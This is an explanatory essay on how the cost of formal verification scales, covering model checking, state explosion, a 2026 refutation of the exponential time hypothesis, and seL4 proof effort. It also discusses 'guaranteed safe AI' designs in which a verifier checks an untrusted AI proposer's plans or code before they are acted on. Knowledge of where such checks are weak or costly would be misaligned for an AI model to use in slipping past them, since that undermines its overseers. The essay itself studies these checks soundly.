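# Whether the cost of verification grows faster than the capability of the systems being verified

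## The question and what verification costs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case that a stated model allows. The specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. The field took shape in the 1980s. By 2000, according to *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs. Software was harder to verify. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026), who spent twelve years on formal methods before he moved to testing, recalls "islands of success", among them a verified compiler, in a field that otherwise had little practical effect because its methods would not scale.

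Several proposals for safe AI would use verification in a new way, by letting a capable AI system act only after its plan, controller or code had passed a check against a specification and a world model. A controller is a rule that keeps turning sensor readings into commands, as an autopilot does, and a world model is a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the system's output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls designs with a world model, a specification and a verifier "guaranteed safe AI". Nobody has to trust the proposer, which is the person, program or AI system that produces the thing being checked. But each output must be checked, and outputs grow more complex as proposers improve. Whether checking them remains practical depends first on what resources it requires.

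### Proof and testing

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and describe the work in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. One small function takes a number x and returns its remainder on division by 3,329, using two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. The specification requires that, for every x below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder. A tester would run the function on some inputs and check the answers, and could try all 6,658 in this case. But a function of two arbitrary 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to test. The proof instead treats x as a symbol. Software steps through the code and leaves three facts of arithmetic to establish: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction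 does not go below zero, and the result equals the remainder. An automatic procedure then proves all three for every permitted x at once.

Donaldson repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never rule them out. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) distinguishes a test, which supports a claim that some case exists, from a proof, which supports a claim about all cases. Statistics narrow the gap only under assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

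The weak point of the stronger claim is its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee what it is supposed to. In the SymCrypt work, this includes the compiler, the two tools that translate the code into Lean, the formal specifications, hand-written descriptions of certain processor instructions, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. The theorems do not cover timing leaks. For this reason, Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the proved properties instead.

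The specification for a plan or a controller usually concerns outcomes. Whether a drone hits a person depends on its commands, the wind and where people walk, so the proof needs a world model. Nobody can model wind exactly, but a sound overapproximation is enough. This is a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If a drone stays in its corridor under every gust up to 15 metres per second, it also stays there on a day when gusts reach 10. The drawback is false alarms, since a controller may fail the check because of behaviour that never happens in reality.

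In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the proof and the software checks it. In model checking, a program automatically explores the state space, the set of all situations a system can be in, and checks whether a property always holds. This needs far less human skill, but the state space typically grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each can have 10^10 joint states, and adding an eleventh multiplies that number by ten.

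### Five costs and who pays them

People have mostly written the specifications themselves. Ho and colleagues translated published cryptographic standards into Lean as closely to line by line as they could, so that a reviewer could compare the two, and then ran the result on official test data. Most software has no such standard. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for the verification company Runtime Verification, uses the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before proving anything about the queue, somebody must decide whether to prove memory safety or the order of items, whether memory can run out, and which operations count as indivisible.

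The proof does not reveal errors made at this stage. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench study by Cornish and colleagues, who gave an AI translator the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator wrote it in Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible, anything follows from it, and the false step becomes a provable theorem. AI does make specifications faster to write. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports about 28 minutes per program for an AI agent that writes them, compared with five calendar months that people spent specifying and verifying one parser by hand. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over test programs and the second comes from a single real project.

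The second part of the work is modelling the world in which the system operates. For code, that world is largely the programming language and the machine, and somebody has to define both mathematically. According to Donaldson, about 4,000 of the 42,000 lines of formal development in CompCert, a verified C compiler, define the languages involved. AI agents now build some models cheaply. *Specula* (2026) describes agents that write a model of existing system code and then model-check it, at a median cost of $57 per system across 48 systems. Most of the money went into building the models and instrumenting the code. Physical and social surroundings can be harder to model. Engineers have modelled the environment of an aircraft controller by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for the world economy.

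Proof search, the work of finding a proof, was long the largest part of verification. CompCert's correctness proof takes up 32,000 lines, more than five for each line of the compiler itself. Tegmark and Omohundro explain that proofs are hard to find because a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. Splitting a goal into separate lemmas makes the search much smaller. With two choices per symbol, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates for one proof of 40 symbols, but only about 2.1 million in total for two proofs of 20 symbols. Finding the right split used to take an expert, but by 2026 AI systems did much of that work too. Early in their project, Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one component of an encryption algorithm. By September 2026, an AI agent took about a week, plus a few days of human review, to specify,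 write and verify a whole additional algorithm. The researchers decline to calculate a productivity gain from these times because their tools improved over the same period.

Proof checking, which means mechanically confirming that each step of a given proof is valid, takes little work by comparison, and computers do it. A checker for the proof language Metamath fits in 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time, so a proof twice as long takes twice as long to check. Researchers dispute whether checking is easier than producing in general, but a formal proof is easy to check because every step is written out. A formal proof is one kind of certificate, which is evidence supplied with a claim that lets a simple program confirm the claim.

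Another cost is verifying the code again after someone changes it. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that such changes would doom verification, because nothing makes a modified program easier to verify than the original. Even with automatic provers, engineers at Amazon Web Services, whom Donaldson cites, found that code which had passed its check stopped passing after small and seemingly unrelated edits. People used to repair the proofs, but in the SymCrypt project agents do most of that work. Unlike the other four costs, this one recurs for as long as the system is in use.

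A buyer can also require the proposer to deliver the proof. *SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how many more tokens (fragments of words) this takes when the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 repairs faults in real software. The model read 200,000 tokens per attempt when it only had to fix the code, and 438,000 when it also had to write a specification and a proof. With a ready-made specification, the latter figure fell to 376,000. Requiring a proof therefore roughly doubled the number of tokens read, a modest increase by historical standards.

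### Capability and complexity

A proposer can become more capable, completing tasks it couldn't before, without its output becoming more complex and taking more work to verify. But capability and complexity can also increase together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude turned a theorem whose first human proof ran to 129 pages into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Lean can check them, but most of the text is machine-written, and Anthropic concedes that it is not yet in a form that Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, would accept.

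One can also grow without the other, since a better engineer often finds the shorter design. As an exercise, Tegmark and Omohundro propose training a neural network on data from the sorting algorithm Quicksort, then having software recover an algorithm from the network. Both can sort, but the recovered algorithm is a short program of a kind people know how to reason about, while the network is a large table of numbers. Anecdotal reports from practice also support this. According to Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the team behind the Sui blockchain found that verifying its fee mechanism led to a simpler one.

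A proposer has little incentive to produce a simpler output unless the checker rejects outputs that take too much work to verify. Progress in AI can therefore make outputs larger or simpler, and it can also reduce the work that proofs require, so a forecast of capability alone is not enough to predict how the cost of verification will change.

### When the total cost rises

As a simple first model, suppose the size of the systems being verified grows by a factor of g each year, the work of verifying a system grows as its size to the power a, and the price of a unit of that work falls by a factor of d each year. The total cost is then multiplied by g^a/d each year, so it rises when g^a is greater than d and falls when g^a is less than d.

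Take invented numbers, with systems that triple in size each year (g = 3) and work that becomes five times cheaper (d = 5):

| Year | Size | Price per unit of work | Total cost if a = 2 | Total cost if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.008 | 5.83 | 0.22 |

The same growth and price cuts can give opposite results depending on the exponent a, and the break-even value is about 1.46. The value of a depends largely on how the parts of a system affect one another. If engineers can verify each part alone, twice as many parts means twice the work, and a is 1. If every part can interfere with every other, the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of parts, and a is near 2. Donaldson cites an empirical study of large verified developments in which the length of a proof grew with the square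 of the length of the statement proved. That is suggestive, but the study measured the length of statements, not the size of systems. Size is also a rough measure, since the cost of a check in *Specula* followed the complexity of the code more closely than its size. Where work grows exponentially with size, as it can in model checking, no fixed a describes the growth and no constant rate of price cuts can keep up with it indefinitely.

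The time needed to formalise a proof has certainly fallen. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a blog post, estimates that formalising a 166-page OpenAI paper would take 132,800 person-hours. This figure combines a 2005 rule of thumb of forty hours per textbook page with a guess that a research page takes twenty times as long. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The factor of twenty is only a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, not person-hours, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

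Each of the five costs has its own a and d, however, and *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that AI has cut the cost of producing proofs without, by itself, cutting the cost of trusting them. Suppose proof search makes up 99 percent of the total cost and falls by 40 percent a year, while human review of specifications makes up 1 percent and rises by 50 percent a year. After five years the two are about equal, and the total is about 15 percent of its starting level. From then on the cost of review, negligible at the start, drives the total up, and in the twelfth year the total passes its starting level.

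Verification may still be worth its cost even as that cost rises. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that for most software, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving there are none, partly because users bear the harm. Verification becomes more worthwhile when a failure could be catastrophic.

### The main answers

Pessimists hold that as systems grow and their parts interact, the amount of checking needed grows faster than each check gets easier. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that an AI system can be required to find the proof before it acts, however hard the search, leaving others only the easy task of checking it.

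Others would reduce what has to be verified. Some argue that limited guarantees are enough, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or a simple backup controller that takes over when a complex one moves outside safe limits. Advocates of synthesis would generate systems automatically from their specifications, so that the systems are correct by construction and nobody has to verify an arbitrary design afterwards.

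Tolmach and Klaus argue that the main effort in verification lies in specifications and models, which have already become the bottleneck because proofs are now easy to produce. Kleppmann expects the same shift but is less concerned about it, since writing a specification is much faster than writing a proof by hand.

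## State explosion in checking chips and protocols

Model checking has always faced growth too fast for any steady fall in prices to offset. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France introduced the method in 1981. The three recall in *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture, that people had until then verified programs by writing proofs by hand, and that a very short program could need a paper of many pages.

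### Searching every state

As an example, two delivery robots share a narrow doorway. Each robot is idle, waiting or crossing. Only one robot moves at a time, and a waiting robot may start to cross only if the other is not crossing. These rules define a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a starting state and the possible steps from each state. Each state is a pair, such as "robot 1 waiting, robot 2 idle", and there are nine pairs.

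The engineer writes the required property in temporal logic, a formal language for describing change over time. One widely used version, computation tree logic (CTL), treats the future as a branching tree of possible runs. AG means "at every moment of every possible future", and AF means "sooner or later in every possible future". If C1 stands for "robot 1 is crossing" and C2 for "robot 2 is crossing", then AG ¬(C1 ∧ C2) means that the robots never cross at the same time.

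The model checker starts with both robots idle and lists every state they can reach in one step, then every new state they can reach from those, and so on. It finds two new states, then three, then two, then none, which makes eight including the starting state. The ninth possible state, with both robots crossing, is never reached, so the property holds for runs of any length.

If a programmer makes looking at the doorway and entering it two separate steps, the search reaches the bad state and returns the path that led there, called a counterexample: both robots wait, robot 1 sees an empty doorway, robot 2 sees an empty doorway, robot 1 enters, robot 2 enters. Clarke thought it was impossible to overestimate the value of counterexamples for debugging, and some people use model checkers only to find them.

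Even the original design fails a second test, AG (W1 → AF C1), which requires that whenever robot 1 waits, it eventually crosses. Robot 2 can cross, come back, queue and cross again forever while robot 1 waits. This counterexample is a loop of three states. A turn-taking rule would fix the problem.

### Ten robots

Nine states are no trouble for anyone. But joint states multiply with every added component, and Clarke and colleagues call this the state explosion problem. Put the robots in a warehouse with 100 grid positions (a simplification, since real positions are continuous) and let a computer examine a billion joint states per second:

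| Robots | Joint states | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| 7 | 10^14 | 28 hours |
| 10 | 10^20 | about 3,170 years |
| 11 | 10^22 | about 317,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could check a warehouse with one and a half more robots in the same time. If speeds doubled every year, the warehouse could add a robot roughly every six and a half years. Memory would also run out, because a table with one bit for each of the 10^20 states would fill 12.5 million terabytes. Data multiplies the states just as extra components do, since a counter of n bits has 2^n states.

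In the worst case, checking a CTL property takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the size of the formula. Clarke and Emerson's first algorithm was slower, taking time that grew with the square of the number of states. The linear-time method is fast when the model fits in memory, but for ten robots and a formula with five operators it still takes about 5 × 10^20 steps.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system, so it can't express "the system can always be restarted", which is about the different futures possible at each point. Checking an LTL property takes time proportional to the size of the model but exponential in the size of the formula, because the checker may have to track every combination of the formula's requirements that a run has yet to meet. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer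 can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in PSPACE. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. In practice, this result worries engineers less than its name suggests. A formula of size 5 multiplies the work by about 32, and Emerson judged the factor tolerable because formulas are usually small and models very large.

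An engineer can describe a system with 10^20 states in ten short programs, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of programs. Even deciding whether the system can ever reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete in the size of that short description. Clarke therefore describes state explosion as unavoidable in the worst case, and says that the problem drove much of the research in his field.

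### How practice moved the limit

Early model checkers listed states one by one. According to Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001), this generally restricted them to designs with fewer than a million states, or about twenty latches. A latch is a circuit element that stores one bit, so twenty latches have 2^20 possible states, just over a million. Most industrial circuits were far too large to check this way.

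In the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, saw that a checker could handle whole sets of states at once. The set of all 64-bit numbers whose first bit is 0 has 2^63 members, but it can be described in a few words. McMillan used binary decision diagrams, which represent a set as a chart of yes-or-no questions about bits, asked in a fixed order, with identical parts of the chart merged. The checker computes the successors of an entire set by operating on its diagram. *Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) applied the idea to a simple pipelined circuit. Later refinements raised the number of states a checker could handle past 10^100.

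The limit now depends on the size of the diagrams rather than the number of states, so these figures don't mean that it moved from 10^6 states to 10^100. Suppose a diagram has to represent all pairs of equal 32-bit numbers. If it tests the bits alternately, one from each number, it needs 98 nodes. If it tests all the bits of the first number and then all the bits of the second, it needs almost 13 billion, because it needs a separate branch for every possible value of the first number. For the middle bits of a product, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers whatever order the bits are tested in, so no ordering made the method practical for large multipliers.

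Partial-order reduction avoids checking independent steps in every possible order. If ten robots in ten separate rooms each take one step, they can do so in 3,628,800 different orders, which pass through 1,024 joint states and all end in the same one. When the steps don't affect each other and the property doesn't depend on their order, the checker can follow a single order and visit only 11 states. The saving disappears if the robots share a room, because their steps can then affect each other.

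Bounded model checking, introduced in the late 1990s, gives up completeness for speed. The tool writes one large logical formula with a separate copy of the system's variables for each of, say, 50 steps. The formula is true only if the first copy is a starting state, each copy follows from the one before, and at least one is bad. A SAT (satisfiability) solver then looks for values that make the formula true. A modern solver guesses a value, works out what follows, and when it reaches a contradiction, records the combination of guesses responsible so that it never tries that combination again. Any solution it finds is a counterexample. If there is none, the system has no bug within 50 steps, and the solver can supply evidence of this for another program to check. The system may still have a bug at step 51. A 64-bit counter that starts at zero and fails only at its highest value fails after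 2^64 − 1 steps, which is too many to write out in a formula.

Abstraction reduces the number of states to check by leaving out detail. If the checker records only which half of the warehouse each robot is in, ten robots have 1,024 joint states instead of 10^20. The abstract model allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so a proof that it never reaches a bad state also holds for the real system, but an error found in it may be false. Cabodi, Nocco and Quer explain in *Improving SAT-based Bounded Model Checking* that when an estimated set of reachable states includes bad states, those may all be states that the estimate added. Abstraction refinement, which Clarke and others automated around 2000, checks for such false alarms by replaying each abstract counterexample on the real system. If the replay works, the bug is real; otherwise, the tool adds the detail that ruled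 the path out and tries again. This can continue until the tool has restored all the detail.

IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, also uses a SAT solver but never unrolls the system. It looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and excludes all bad states. It builds the invariant from small facts, using solver queries that each cover a single step. An invariant proves that no run of any length reaches a bad state, including runs too long for bounded model checking. But some systems have only enormous invariants, and on these IC3 runs out of time or memory, like other methods.

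### What industry paid

Chip makers had a reason to pay for this, because they cannot patch silicon after shipping it. Intel took a $475 million charge in 1994 because its Pentium processor divided some numbers wrongly. Cache coherence protocols were another early target. Processors that share memory keep local copies of it, and the protocol must stop any of them from using an outdated copy. McMillan tried his checker on a commercial multiprocessor from Encore Computer, and in 1992 Clarke's group found errors in the coherence protocol of Futurebus+, a published IEEE standard. Researchers also applied symbolic model checking to a model of a Boeing aircraft's electrical power system, though they had to develop new ways to keep the diagrams small.

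Intel's engineers reported in 2009 that they had verified the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions using symbolic simulation, a close relative of model checking, and had dropped conventional coverage-driven testing of it altogether. The work took about twenty person-years, which is a lot of labour for a method whose appeal was automation. Much of the labour in such projects goes into describing what each operation should do and dividing the problem into pieces that the tools can handle.

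Amazon Web Services applied model checking to protocols. In 2015 its engineers reported that the method had found a design fault that could make DynamoDB, a database service, lose data. The fault had escaped design review, code review and testing, and the shortest path to it had 35 steps. The search ran on ten rented machines. Engineers needed two to three weeks to learn the specification language well enough to get useful results, which probably cost the company more than the machines did. By 2026 AI agents were also doing some of the engineers' work, and *Specula* reports a median cost of $57 per system.

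In each of these cases, the company that owned the design paid for the check and chose which parts to check. Intel verified only one cluster of the Core i7, and Amazon's engineers checked a model of DynamoDB's design rather than its code. The industrial record is therefore good evidence that people can check well-chosen parts of large systems, but weaker evidence about whole systems.

### The refuted hypothesis

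These tools rely heavily on SAT solvers, so a limit on SAT would also limit them. For decades theorists thought they knew roughly where that limit was. The standard version of the problem they study is 3-SAT, which starts with a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of up to three variables or their negations to be true. The task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments to n variables takes about 2^n steps. As of August 2026 the best known method took about 1.307^n, according to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. With 100 variables, that reduces the number of steps from about 10^30 to about 4 × 10^11, but the growth is still exponential.

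The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). A stronger version, SETH, covers clauses with up to k variables and holds that as k grows, the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to 2^n. The evidence is mostly that researchers have failed to find much faster algorithms. *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (Beame, 2024) points to more than 50 years in which the best algorithms barely improved on brute force. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) observes that all the known approaches have the same limit, a saving that shrinks in proportion to 1/k. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the complexity theorist Lance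 Fortnow conceded that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions as strong as SETH, but thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own within a day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model, which found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both companies' algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Their running time is 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √log n. That exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, so ETH is false. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) implies ETH, so SETH is false too. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, and people soon produced shorter arguments. *An elementary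 refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports one of these, an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The square root comes from a recursion described in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026). Anthropic's algorithm turns the counting problem into one huge sum over a network of K nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Brute force tries every setting of every string. The algorithm instead rewrites the tests that make two nodes agree on their shared string as sums and differences of simpler terms. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats this on the merged network. Each level of recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per bit by 1/√2. After t levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2^t while the exponent has shrunk by a factor of √(2^t), so the exponent falls extremely slowly, in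 proportion to 1/√log K.

The refutation removes the support for many hardness results, several of which Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Under ETH, for example, finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points essentially required the obvious method, which takes around n^k time. Under SETH, no method for finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list could be substantially faster than the quadratic one. These statements may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but the old arguments for them no longer work.

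Many of the lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this claim, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. For example, ETH implied that finding a tour that visits every point of a planar network once could not take time 2^o(√n), where o(√n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis implies only that it cannot take time 2^(n^(1/2−ε)). Majdoddin proves that one class of algorithms related to Anthropic's can never reach 2^(n^(1−ε)) for 3-SAT, which gives the older hypothesis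 some support but does not rule out other kinds of algorithm doing so.

P versus NP is also still open. It asks whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, and a running time of 2^(n log log n / √log n) grows far faster than any polynomial. With the hidden constant set to 1, logarithms in base 2 and n = 2^64, the exponent is three quarters of n, so the running time is about 2^(1.4 × 10^19), whereas a cubic algorithm would take 2^192.

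The speed-up also doesn't carry over to every hard search problem. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables, as Fortnow explains, and the best algorithms for the problem still take around 2^n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an example in which a small increase in variables is enough to lose the gain. Some network problems require the chosen points to be connected, and a natural formula for this uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new bound becomes roughly n √log n log log n, which is worse than trying every subset of the n points.

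### Whether the new algorithms help real solvers

Majdoddin notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic papers both say their algorithms are not meant to be run. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger input. Majdoddin computes the input size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods. In the easiest case he considers, with one clause per variable, his improvements reduce that size from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. For general formulas he estimates 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables, and he argues that no algorithm built on the same grid-like recursion can overtake the older methods below about 2^6000, whatever its constants.

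A further obstacle in model checking is that unrolling a system multiplies the number of variables. A system with b bits of state has at most 2^b states, so listing them all takes about 2^b operations. Unrolling it for T steps gives a formula with at least T × b variables, and the new bound applies to all of them. The bound improves on listing the states only if it shrinks the exponent by more than a factor of T. For an unrolling of 50 steps, with the constant again set to 1, b would have to exceed roughly 2^990000.

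The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the case for state explosion, which rests on PSPACE-completeness and the belief that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm. ETH did supply a more exact claim, that SAT-based checking must take time 2^(cn) in the worst case, which no longer holds.

### Hard in theory, easy in practice, and the reverse

A worst-case result guarantees only that some inputs are hard. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, yet engineers do it routinely. SAT solvers handle formulas from chip design with over a million variables, a size at which the worst-case bound of 1.307^n has no practical meaning. Industry later adopted model checking, so it would have been a mistake to predict in 1985 that its complexity would prevent this.

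A good worst-case bound does not guarantee that checking is practical. CTL checking takes linear time but is infeasible on a model with 10^20 listed states. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was the largest improvement in the worst-case theory of SAT for decades, yet it made no solver faster. The refutation should still lower confidence in forecasts that treat a long record of failed attempts as a permanent limit. In the simple cost model with size to the power a, cheaper labour or computing changes only the price d, while a better algorithm can change a. AI systems now find such algorithms, and the next one could be practical.

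The amount of computation a check takes depends mostly on the system's structure, meaning how its parts depend on each other. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable have hardly any structure to exploit, and researchers conjecture that they are the hardest of their size. Solvers can fail on random formulas with several hundred variables, a tiny fraction of the number they can handle in formulas from chip designs. Engineers also have trouble predicting whether a check will be easy or hard. When a checker runs out of time, they don't learn whether the design is unsafe or just hard to check.

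This matters for AI proposers because model checking's good record comes from systems that people designed in modules small enough for a team to understand. If an AI system optimises a warehouse purely for speed, nothing in its objective keeps the robots' movements separable, and a joint plan in which every robot reacts to every other could again leave the checker with 10^20 states to check.

A different design can make the same warehouse much easier to check. Suppose a central program grants each grid position to at most one robot at a time, and a robot may enter only a position it has been granted. One robot's state is then its own position and the next position it holds a grant for, if any, which gives 100 × 101 = 10,100 states. For each position, the central program has 11 possibilities, since one of ten robots holds it or none does. Checking every robot and every position separately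 takes about 102,000 states in total, ignoring messages in transit. This total grows linearly with the number of robots, so an eleventh robot adds about 10,200 states instead of multiplying the total by 100. The drawbacks are that robots sometimes have to wait for a grant and that someone has to devise the rule.

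## Proof effort for the seL4 operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel is harder than the warehouse to divide into parts that people can check separately. The kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved every service they could, such as file systems and device drivers, into ordinary programs. The remaining core passes messages between programs, switches the processor from one to another and controls what each may access. In July 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales finished proving its C code correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof and breaks down the labour that went into it.

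### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines the effects of each operation that are visible to a program using the kernel. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and software translated it into Isabelle from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The C code is the kernel itself, which engineers wrote by hand so that they could tune it for speed.

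The abstract specification might let the kernel pick any waiting program to run next, while the executable specification takes the first program in a queue and the C code stores that queue as records linked by memory addresses. The C code is correct if it does only what the abstract specification allows. Computer scientists call this relation refinement. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

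Four fifths of the effort in the first of these proofs went into invariants, such as the rule that nothing in the kernel still refers to memory it has freed. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, even those that seem unrelated to it.

Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typing errors. The proof also reduced the work needed for later proofs. The team proved that programs cannot change data without permission by reasoning only about the abstract specification, which took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that the same proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long.

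### The labour behind the proof

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the project's own summary, lists 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500, and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. People often quote the 200,000 lines together with 20 person-years of work. Gernot Heiser, a member of the team, corrects both numbers in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on his blog microkerneldude. He writes that software generated some of the proof and people wrote 165,000 lines, although the project's summary describes all 200,000 as manually written. The 20 person-years include work on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself.

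Of those 11 person-years, the first refinement proof took about eight and the second about three. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so the proof took five times as much labour. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would need only six person-years of proof, because the tools now existed. Including development, the total would be eight person-years, twice what a standard estimating tool predicts for the same kernel without any proof. The original project took more than five times the predicted labour.

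The whole project cost $362 per line of code, or a little over $3 million in total. By the industry's rule of thumb, conventional certification to a high level cost $1,000 per line and provided weaker assurance. The Australian government, which funded NICTA, bore much of the cost.

### How proofs grow with their statements

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues looked for a way to predict the size of a proof. They collected 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and from the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. For each lemma, they counted the distinct definitions in its statement and the total lines needed to prove it. Proof size consistently grew with the square of the number of definitions, so a statement with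 100 definitions would need about four times as much proof as one with 50.

Heiser finds this intuitive because whether code preserves an invariant depends on how much data can affect the code and how much other code can affect that data. If each operation must be proved to preserve each invariant, a kernel with 20 operations and 20 invariants requires 400 proofs, and one with 40 of each requires 1,600.

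Two companion studies connect this result to labour. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the person-weeks spent on each part of the seL4 proof rose in proportion to that part's length. They also found that the length of the C code behind each kernel call was proportional to the length of its specification. If both relationships hold, and a specification twice as long needs four times the proof, total effort would grow with the square of code size, making a equal to 2 in the cost model with size to the power a.

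The three studies did not measure quite the same things, however. One counted lines of specification and another counted definitions in lemmas, and Klein and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that the two counts are correlated. The square law also depends on leaving out any definition that the proof never used, which the researchers did because people often state a lemma in more detail than it needs. Without this correction, the correlation was much weaker in most of the projects. But nobody knows for certain which definitions a proof will use until the proof is written, and a short proof can't use many, so some correlation is inevitable. The researchers reply that an experienced engineer could discard the obviously irrelevant definitions in advance.

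When Jasmin Blanchette and colleagues applied the same method to the whole archive, the square law fitted only about 50 of some 200 entries well, though software verifications were the best represented among those. Four of the six sets of lemmas in the original study came from seL4, and the constant in front of the square varied widely between sets. There is fairly good evidence that proof grew faster than size within this project. The evidence for an exponent of 2 in other systems is much weaker, and none of the evidence comes from proofs written by AI.

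### Dividing a quadratic cost

If the square law held for whole systems, large ones would be infeasible to verify. A system of 10 million lines, about 1,200 times the size of seL4, would take roughly 15 million person-years.

In his post, Heiser explains how modularity could help. Suppose verifying a system with a specification of size S takes S^2 units of effort. If engineers divide the system into k independent modules, each with a specification of size S/k, verifying one module takes (S/k)^2 units and verifying all k takes k × (S/k)^2 = S^2/k. Verifying ten modules therefore takes a tenth of the effort of verifying a single system of the same total size.

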